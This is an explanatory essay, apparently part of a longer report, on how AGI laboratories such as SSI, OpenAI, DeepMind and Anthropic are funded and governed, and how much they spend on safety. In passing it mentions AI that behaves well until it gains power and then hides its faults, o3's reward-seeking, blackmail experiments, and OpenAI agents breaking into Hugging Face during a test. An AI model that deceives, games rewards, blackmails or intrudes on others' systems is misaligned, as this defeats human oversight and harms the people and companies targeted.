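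The comparison with aeroplanes works for failures like this one, which are visible, limited and easy to reverse, but not for an AI that behaves well only until it has enough power to misbehave, which is Byrnes's King Lear problem. An airline can ground a faulty aircraft after the first crash, but such an AI would have a reason to hide its fault. Wide release also leads more people to depend on a model before anyone discovers its faults.

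A developer can learn some of this without selling anything, by giving a model to a few thousand volunteers or to outside evaluators. Paying customers add many more users and uses, which matter most for finding rare failures. A fault that appears once in a million conversations probably won't show up in a trial of 10,000, but it will occur every day in a service with a billion users.

### A laboratory with nothing to sell

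In 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, intending to work without customers. The company promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and a business model that would insulate its work from short-term commercial pressures.

Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no revenue. In November 2025, Sutskever said it had raised $3 billion. By July 2026 it had raised more than $7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

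Having no customers didn't protect SSI from richer rivals. Meta tried to buy it in 2025. Sutskever refused, but Gross, then chief executive, left for Meta's new superintelligence laboratory. Patel asked whether a co-founder would leave a company making breakthroughs. Sutskever replied that the move had let Gross cash out a lot of his stake, and that nobody else from SSI had gone to Meta. His explanation is plausible, but outsiders had no SSI research to check it against.

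Sutskever also argued that SSI could compete on research with much larger companies:

- Most of the huge sums that rivals raise for compute go to serving customers.
- Their research compute has to cover many kinds of model and many product features.
- So the amount they spend on any one new idea is much closer to what SSI can spend.
- Testing a new idea doesn't take the largest computers anyway.

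Epoch's figures only partly support the first step. Serving customers used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, which left about $8 billion for research. If SSI had spent its entire $3 billion on compute over two years, it would have had $1.5 billion a year. SSI could match OpenAI only if OpenAI put less than a fifth of its research compute into comparable work. That could be true, given how many projects OpenAI runs, but its accounts don't show it. Patel similarly objected that OpenAI reportedly spent more on experiments in a year than SSI had raised in total.

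The last step is stronger. Besides the two graphics cards of 2012, Sutskever cited the original paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. No experiment in that paper used more than 64 chips, which he estimated would equal about two of today's. Patel replied that the transformer became famous only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and asked how SSI would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer. Sutskever agreed about the history but said SSI had enough compute to convince itself and everyone else.

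Eight months later, on July 27, 2026, SSI announced a "substantial" investment from the chipmaker Nvidia that would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes SSI as saying that its research had become "worth scaling". This fits what Sutskever had said about needing less compute at the start. It also suggests that a laboratory can go without customers more easily while it is testing ideas than when it has to pay for the chips to build a large system from them.

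### From straight shot to gradual release

SSI called itself a "straight-shot" laboratory, which would go directly to superintelligence without selling weaker systems on the way. When Patel asked whether that was still the plan, Sutskever said, "Maybe." He still liked the idea of staying out of the market's "rat race", which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said SSI might change course because superintelligence might take a long time and because it is valuable for the world to see powerful AI at work. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person, and then go beyond people, was 5 to 20 years away.

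He added that even a straight shot would include a gradual release. He imagines the first superintelligence as being like a brilliant 15-year-old who is eager to learn but doesn't know much yet. Copies of it would learn to be programmers or doctors on the job, so a straight shot would only delay contact with users.

A model that keeps learning after release is harder to make safe, because it may become quite different from the one its developer tested. A company that has sold weaker versions for years will have seen many of the ways people misuse a model or cause it to behave badly. SSI would first encounter these problems with a much more capable system, unless it released a weaker one first or kept the first release very small.

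Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported on August 26 that the investor Gavin Baker expected SSI's first language model within days, and that some of SSI's investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. According to the rumours, the model can update itself while it reads, which existing models can't do. SSI had said that its investors and business model were aligned with its single goal, so such pressure would be a bad sign for the original plan. But Globes gives no source for the pressure, and much of what it says about the model comes from unnamed experts.

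By then SSI had published no research in two years, and for most of that time its website had little more than a mission statement and a way to apply for jobs, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). In early December there was still no clear sign of a public launch.

### Other ways to start without a product

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, also raised money before it had a product, taking in about $2 billion in mid-2025 at a $12 billion valuation. But it never promised to stay out of the market. That autumn it began publishing research and launched its first product, a service that lets customers train existing open models for their own purposes.

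Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, set up LawZero differently, launching it in June 2025 as a non-profit with about $30 million from donors, including Jaan Tallinn. LawZero aims to build what Bengio calls a Scientist AI, a system designed to understand the world and estimate how likely statements are to be true, without having goals of its own or taking actions. Developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

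Bengio and his colleagues had published the argument for this design before LawZero opened, so researchers who didn't work for him could look for flaws in it from the start. One obvious worry is that somebody could turn a very good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would work best.

His $30 million is less than half a percent of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2025. That might be enough for theory and small experiments, but it wouldn't pay for a frontier model. A non-profit without products can stay independent of customers fairly easily if it doesn't try to build the most capable systems. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a non-profit research institute, goes further and doesn't plan to build an AGI itself. It wants to define safety properties precisely and design mechanisms that guarantee them, as cryptographers do.

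### What outsiders can see

SSI has no products, and so far this has meant less information for outsiders and no safety work they can examine. It promised that safety would always stay ahead of capability but has published no measure of either. The detailed evidence about real models, such as the study of o3's reward-seeking, the blackmail experiments and METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, all comes from companies with customers.

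Those companies don't publish everything either. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had begun to protect its lead by delaying generative AI papers it considered strategically important. But once a company releases a model, users, journalists and rival laboratories can test it and find faults, whether or not the company wants them to.

SSI may be doing excellent safety research in private. Sutskever thinks models generalise much worse than people do, which may explain both why they make odd mistakes and why they are hard to align, since they may also learn human values unreliably. If he is right, a single discovery could make AI both more capable and safer, and publishing it would help every rival. When Patel asked how to make models learn more as people do, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that circumstances made them hard to discuss. SSI avoids the pressure to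 ship products every few months, but it still has competitors and trade secrets.

A laboratory that releases nothing also puts fewer people at risk, but some risk remains. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test that involved no customers. SSI will face the same danger once it has powerful systems, and fewer outsiders will be able to notice.

The company could let outsiders see more of its work without selling anything. It could publish its safety tests while keeping its training methods secret, or give independent evaluators the kind of access METR had at OpenAI. It has already given Nvidia a rare look at its research before Nvidia invested.

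## How do funders and ownership shape what a project does?

SSI has no customers, but it still depends on whoever pays for its chips. Every AGI project near the frontier has this problem, because training costs grow much faster than donations usually do. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training the most expensive models rose about 2.4-fold a year from 2016. If a project's training costs grew at that rate, and donations covered all of them at first but grew by only 20 percent a year, donations would cover half the costs after one year and about 6 percent after four.

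An AGI project may depend on investors, a parent company or suppliers willing to lend. Some of these funders get votes or a seat on the board. Others release money only when the project meets conditions in the contract. Even a funder with no formal rights has influence if the project will need its money again. Staff who own shares gain when a funding round raises the company's value, so they have a reason to side with investors.

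### OpenAI outgrows its donors

OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015. According to Murray and Andhov's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026), Elon Musk and other entrepreneurs pledged $1 billion so that it could develop AI for humanity's benefit, free of commercial pressure. OpenAI later said it had received only about $130 million in donations. Musk gave $38 million of that, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

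By 2017 the founders thought AGI would cost billions of dollars a year, and they discussed setting up a company that could raise the money. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive. In an email that later became an exhibit in his lawsuit, cofounders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told him that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk stopped his regular donations. In early 2018 he proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, and left the board when the others refused.

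A non-profit has no shares, so Musk never owned any of OpenAI. His influence came from supplying more than a quarter of its donations, and he lost it when OpenAI found money elsewhere. Sam Altman, who became chief executive, testified at the 2026 trial that Musk had "abandoned us" and put OpenAI in a very difficult position. Musk says he was responding to deception.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could take investment. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any profit beyond that would go to the non-profit, which stayed formally in charge. Investors would reach the cap only if OpenAI became extremely profitable, and until then they had as much reason to want more profit as investors in any other company. The cap therefore did little to reduce everyday commercial pressure.

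Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and more than $13 billion in total. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and the non-profit's board would decide when OpenAI had built AGI. But OpenAI trained its models in Microsoft's data centres and needed more of them every year, so a serious dispute with Microsoft would have put its work at risk long before the board had to make that decision.

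OpenAI's founders had also promised openness. The company released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, then sold access to GPT-3 in 2020 while keeping the model itself private. Withholding a model can limit misuse and also help a company sell access to it, so this change alone doesn't show whether safety or revenue took priority.

### The board fires Altman

On November 17, 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed Altman because it had lost confidence in his candour. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many also had money at stake because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to remove him, lost their board seats.

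OpenAI's board had the legal right to fire the chief executive, but it couldn't stop the staff from leaving. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the non-profit would have controlled a company with hardly any researchers, and the researchers who left would have continued their work without a non-profit board overseeing them.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks OpenAI's directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes a paper in which Fried and Idan Reiter compare OpenAI to the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the brand's Israeli partner. Unilever lost billions in market value, then gave the partner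 permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls. Fried points out that Altman is still at OpenAI, while the directors who cared about safety and several leading safety researchers have left.

The crisis wasn't only a contest between safety and profit, though. A law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI's new board concluded that the directors dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because they were concerned about product safety or the pace of development. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Toner and McCauley testified in 2026 about Altman's truthfulness. The directors gave staff very little explanation at the time, so a board that had prepared its case might have done better. But firing the chief executive was the non-profit's strongest power, and it failed the first time the board used it.

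### Investors ask for a new structure

The next rounds of funding came with deadlines for OpenAI to restructure. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if it didn't restructure within two years. A $40 billion round led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank in 2025 could shrink to $20 billion if the restructuring wasn't complete by the end of that year.

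OpenAI's first plan would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. In October the operating business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft 27 percent, and other investors and employees the remaining 47 percent.

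The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors, and its safety committee can veto decisions that affect safety. The attorneys general also required directors to disregard shareholders' financial interests when making these decisions. On paper, these rules are stricter than any that investors would have asked for.

Fried doubts that OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general will constrain the company much. He told Gioino that Altman selected the company's current board, and nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on it, so they would have to check themselves. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to loosen the agreement. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that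 Altman had already called a listing the "most likely path" because of the capital OpenAI needs.

The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, roughly a thousand times what donors had given. Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, told the jury that the Foundation had hired its first employees only a month before the trial and that it mainly made grants. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) quotes his comparison with a bank robber who takes a million dollars and defends himself by saying he left $100 million behind.

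### What the verdict decided

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, five years after it set up its for-profit subsidiary. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, that OpenAI's leaders had breached it by building a business on it, and that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Musk wanted both men removed, the conversion reversed, and up to $134 billion paid to OpenAI's non-profit arm.

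Some of the documents looked bad for OpenAI. In private notes from November 2017, Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him", meaning Musk. OpenAI said Musk's lawyers had taken the notes out of context. Its attorney Sarah Eddy argued that there was no evidence of any conditions on Musk's gifts or any promise to stay a non-profit. She also argued that Musk had joined many discussions about a for-profit subsidiary.

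On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as too late. She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal.

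The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, or whether Musk's money had come with enforceable conditions. Murray and Andhov, both law professors, expect an appeal to depend on the deadline too. They think the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold a non-profit to its purpose. The attorneys general secured more from OpenAI through a year of negotiation than Musk, its largest early donor, did through two years of litigation.

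### Donors who paid for a say

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, nearly a quarter of all the donations OpenAI ever reported. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the work its money would fund. It hoped to use the partnership to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

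Karnofsky kept the seat until 2021. During that time OpenAI published its charter, created the capped-profit company and took Microsoft's first $1 billion investment. He may have improved some of these decisions, but the public record doesn't show which. He also had close personal ties to the project. He was engaged to Daniela Amodei when Open Philanthropy made the grant, and he left the board after she and her brother Dario co-founded Anthropic. Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board later that year and lost her seat in the 2023 crisis.

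The foundation got a seat on OpenAI's board for four years, which is a lot of influence for $30 million. But Microsoft's first investment was 33 times larger, and after that OpenAI didn't need the foundation's money. Critics of the grant say it helped start an AI race. The early money probably mattered more than its size suggests, though it's hard to believe OpenAI would have failed without it, given how many wealthy people wanted to fund AI by then.

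Jaan Tallinn, by contrast, bought shares. He invested in DeepMind and in 2021 led Anthropic's first funding round, worth $124 million. An investor who cares about safety can supply money that would otherwise have come from a less careful one, and can talk to the founders. Musk said in 2014 that he had put money into DeepMind mainly to keep an eye on AI. But shareholders lose even this access and influence when somebody buys the company. After OpenAI's board crisis, Tallinn told the news site Semafor that the crisis had exposed the fragility of voluntary governance schemes like OpenAI's, and that the world shouldn't rely on them.

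### DeepMind asks for its independence

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for about £400 million, DeepMind's founders obtained two conditions of the sale, a promise that nobody would use the company's technology for military purposes and an agreement to set up an ethics board. According to a 2019 article by Hal Hodson in The Economist's magazine *1843*, a contract signed before the sale would put that board in control of any AGI DeepMind built.

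Google never announced who sat on the board. It reportedly met once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk was a member of the board, and a few months later he helped found a rival laboratory.

The founders then spent years asking for more independence. They wanted a legal structure like the ones charities use, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that a body made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had written off a £1.1 billion loan to it. An independent DeepMind would still have needed funding on that scale, and Alphabet had little reason to keep paying for technology it didn't control.

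The 2023 merger with Google Brain tied DeepMind more closely to Google's products, and the Gemini chatbot app team joined DeepMind in late 2024. DeepMind still does long-range science, while a separate Alphabet company, Isomorphic Labs, works on drug design. Demis Hassabis leads both. Nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in 2024 objecting to Google's military contracts. In February 2025, Google withdrew its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. The terms of DeepMind's 2014 sale to Google are private, so outsiders can't tell whether the withdrawal breaks them.

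Google's ownership also let DeepMind do research for nine years without having to cover its costs, which no investor would have allowed Webmind to do. That protection lasted until ChatGPT threatened Google's business.

### Anthropic and its trust

Dario Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Amodei has said they believed larger models would keep improving, and that making them safe would take more than scale. He denies that they left because of the Microsoft deal, and says it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision.

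Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the beginning. A conventional board can find it hard to turn down money for the public's sake. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. He says Musk offered so much that the directors' duty to shareholders required them to accept, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests.

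They don't have to give those interests much weight, however. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the legal form lets directors balance the public interest against profit but doesn't make them answerable to the public. It therefore added a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that the trust would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Trust-appointed directors became a majority in April 2026, according to an Anthropic announcement that the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston quotes.

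Anthropic's early investors came partly from the same circle of donors as Open Philanthropy. The largest was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX put in about $500 million in 2022. Amodei has said he kept Bankman-Fried off the board and gave him non-voting shares. FTX collapsed that November, and its administrators later sold the stake, partly to an Abu Dhabi fund. Because the shares were non-voting, the new owners didn't gain control of Anthropic.

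Google and Amazon then invested billions. By 2025 Anthropic was also looking for money in the Gulf, a year after it had reportedly ruled out Saudi investors. In a memo that Wired obtained, Amodei told staff that taking Gulf money would probably enrich dictators, but that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. Qatar's state investment fund joined a funding round that September.

### Selling shares without selling votes

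In November 2026, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, not counting extra shares, in the largest share sale in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company expected to keep about $117 billion after including the extra shares and a private sale to business partners. Anthropic also owes about $70.7 billion over 12 months, mainly for compute and infrastructure. At that rate, the $117 billion would cover about 20 months of payments.

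The founders kept the money and the votes largely separate. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describe five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
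| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders decide who fills those seats as long as most of them agree. Their special share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 percent, but neither can vote on ordinary matters.

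Suppliers can still influence Anthropic through contracts. Broadcom provides it with computing equipment, offers loans to help pay for the equipment, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. Zinner notes that having contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic. The listing also removed some of the conditions on its financing. Google and the chip maker AMD had promised money that Anthropic could draw on only under certain terms, and they paid $12.5 billion of it at once by buying shares.

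The extent of the Trust's power is less clear. In 2024 AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had never published the details, and that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust. Fried considers the shareholders' power the best part of the design. He argues that trustees who know a large majority of investors can remove them will steer the company without going too far, and so avoid another Ben & Jerry's. Both views could be right, since a trust that never goes too far can influence many ordinary decisions but probably can't stop the company from doing something its owners badly want.

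The listing also seems to have changed who can overrule the trustees, who are supposed to act as a check on Anthropic. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders do so if they have the employees' support. The Trust also has a majority of only one seat, and one of its four appointments needs additional approval.

Mowshowitz adds that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four current trustees are the head of a global health organisation, a national security expert, a former chairman of the US central bank and a physicist. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024 for a government job. Trustees choose their own successors, so they could appoint another alignment researcher to the vacant fifth seat at any time.

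### What legal form can hold in place

Legal structures have been most effective at keeping formal control where the founders put it. OpenAI's non-profit still appoints the company's directors after two reorganisations, and Anthropic has taken tens of billions of dollars from Amazon, Google and others without giving them control. These arrangements make it harder for an investor to order a project to drop its safety work.

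Formal governance has worked much less well when the people with formal power opposed someone the project couldn't do without. DeepMind had a contract but depended on Google for funding, and OpenAI's directors had the votes but couldn't stop the staff from leaving. Anthropic's trustees haven't yet had a public conflict with its founders, employees or investors, so nobody knows which side would win.

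Public-benefit status adds little protection by itself. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public purpose, and in a listed company they need at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth. People whom an AI system might harm cannot sue to enforce that duty. Anthropic's stated purpose, developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, is vague enough to justify either releasing a model or holding it back. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told AP that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

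The companies' main defence is that they couldn't have pursued their missions without the capital. Eddy told the jury that Musk's claimed conditions would "tie OpenAI up in knots as it tries to pursue its mission". Musk had written to OpenAI in December 2018 that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately or should forget it. The figures support this defence, since all the donations OpenAI reported would cover about 16 hours of the payments Anthropic has promised for the coming year.

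But this defence assumes that the mission requires a place at the frontier, which critics dispute. It also sets no limit on the compromises it can justify. The reasoning that justified OpenAI's capped-profit structure in 2019 also justified removing the cap in 2025, and within about a year Anthropic's need to stay at the frontier outweighed its reluctance to take Gulf money. A company that can always justify another funding round will find it hard to refuse investors' terms, unless its founders decided beforehand which terms they would reject and gave someone else the power to enforce that decision.

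## How much do AGI developers give to safety, and do their promises hold?

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models if its safety measures fell behind, and OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to alignment. OpenAI closed the team behind its promise within a year, and Anthropic has since replaced its promise with a weaker one. How much these companies ordinarily spend on safety also matters, but none of them publishes a full account, so outsiders have tried counting papers, staff and chips.

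### Papers

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish. In January 2026 Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's going back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A language model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded each safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a curve to each company's share of safety work over time.

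The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its work around 2023.

I wouldn't read much into these trends. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so one misjudged title changes the share in a typical year by 17 percentage points, compared with about 6 for Anthropic. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Finke's post pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program hadn't searched. If Anthropic gradually moved more of its safety writing there, the safety share of its main blog would fall even if its research stayed the same.

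A commenter raised a more basic objection, that companies publish very little of the research that improves their best models. Suppose a laboratory runs 90 capability projects and 10 safety projects, and publishes 5 capability papers and 8 safety papers. Safety then makes up 62 percent of its publications but only 10 percent of its research. If the laboratory becomes more secretive and publishes only 2 capability papers, safety's share of publications rises to 80 percent although its research hasn't changed. Finke had assumed that successful capability results would be published after about six months, but the commenter said that frontier laboratories rarely share them. Greater secrecy could therefore explain part of OpenAI's apparent improvement.

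### People

Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg article *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough estimate of how many people work on safety at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her total as about 373, or 3.4 percent of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had about 200 safety staff, while xAI reportedly had two or three.

Mentat notes that the count leaves "safety" undefined. The total could change a lot depending on whether it includes alignment researchers, people who try to break a model's safeguards, content moderators or policy staff. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts only technical safety work and puts the whole field, including universities and non-profits, at the equivalent of 604 full-time researchers.

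AGI developers disclose little about the resources they give to safety. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked them for the size of their technical safety teams in 2026, only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number. It had "10+" people working on immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks. None of them would count under a definition of safety work that covers only longer-term research.

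Recruitment suggests that the safety share of staff is more likely to fall than to rise. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, classified the jobs that companies were advertising in early March 2026. Sales and related roles made up 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI, up from 17 and 18 percent a year before. Research of every kind made up 12 and 7 percent. Even if a quarter of the research openings were in safety, that would be only 3 percent of Anthropic's openings and less than 2 percent of OpenAI's. (One advertisement can lead to several hires or none, so these are only rough proportions.)

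### Compute

Anthropic has come closest to publishing a real figure for how much it gives to safety. On September 17, 2026, it released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a breakdown of its compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, the company estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute between July 13 and 20.

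This figure is a share of research compute. Customers use at most 27 to 38 percent of total compute, on Gan's reading of the accounts. If research took all the rest, safety got about 4 percent of the total, slightly less than the 5 percent Gan assumed in his reference case. The figure covers a single week, and Anthropic chose what to count as safety. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators who will also monitor such numbers, which would make later figures more trustworthy.

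OpenAI has published a figure for the compute its safety monitoring adds, rather than for its safety work as a whole. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and was adding new monitoring. If the monitoring added 20 percent to every job OpenAI runs, it would use about 17 percent of the company's total compute (20 units of every 120). Monitoring can catch an agent that breaks into another company's computers, but unlike safety research, it isn't a way to make future agents less inclined to try.

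The safety share therefore depends heavily on the definition:

| What counts as safety | Share of what | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time safety jobs at four companies | All employees | 3.4% |
| Safety work at Anthropic, as Anthropic defines it | Research compute | 6% |
| The same work | All compute | about 4% |
| OpenAI's new monitoring, if it covers every job | All compute | 17% |

A company could report a still larger share by counting RLHF, which makes its products better too.

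Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to make such numbers comparable. Each company would log every computing job, including details such as the chips, the person who ran it, the model and the data. It would then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen think companies under pressure could cheat a basic version, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. An error that size would hardly matter for their purpose, which is to verify a slowdown in which capability research might fall from 66 to 20 percent of compute. But if they mean 6 percent of all compute, the error would be larger than Anthropic's safety share.

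### Grades

Some safety practices, such as letting outsiders test a model before release, don't appear in any budget. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers these practices. Seven experts graded nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3.

| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
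| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The last column covers a company's plans for keeping AGI under control, its research on the problem and its support for outside researchers. The institute found that no company had published a plan that quantified the risk of losing control. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind did better than the rest mainly because of their research.

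The grades depend on the judgement of seven people who chose their own weights, and the institute has its own views. One indicator is whether a company took part in the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025. A company that disagrees with the institute about superintelligence therefore loses credit even if its engineers are careful. But these two indicators alone don't explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

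Each of these measures either puts the three leading Western laboratories ahead of most of their rivals or covers only those three. None is evidence that any company gives safety more than a small part of its resources, unless monitoring counts as safety work. The measures differ on which of the three does the most for safety, and they are too crude to settle it.

### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

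On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI far smarter than people. The company said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we’ve secured to date to this effort", and it gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems. The team planned to build an AI researcher about as good as a human one, then use a great deal of compute to run copies of it on alignment work.

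The pledge was narrower than it sounded, because it covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power equalled about 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If the pledge was based on roughly the 2023 figure, it came to about 20,600 chips, or 5 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 and 1.2 percent at the end of 2025. It would have been larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which OpenAI didn't specify. OpenAI also didn't say whether the team would have a fifth of the machines for four years or a fixed amount of computing to use over that time.

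The team apparently never got the compute under any of these readings. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never allocated the 20 percent. Leike wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, ten months into its four-year project, and said it would integrate the work more deeply into its other research.

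That explanation could be reasonable, since alignment researchers who work beside the people training a model may have more influence than those in a separate group. But it doesn't explain the missing compute, which OpenAI could have given to alignment work anywhere in the company.

### Two more teams

OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven members to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the moves.

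This closure is weak evidence that OpenAI was cutting back on safety. Despite its name, the team may have done little alignment research. Ropek quotes OpenAI as saying the team worked on making its systems safe and trustworthy, while Platformer says it existed to promote the company's stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. OpenAI hadn't promised to keep the team for any length of time, and seven people are a small fraction of the roughly 200 safety staff in Olson's count.

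The Preparedness team mattered more because it checked new models for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI dissolved it in August 2026, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says existing departments took over the team's duties. The team's head had held the job only since February.

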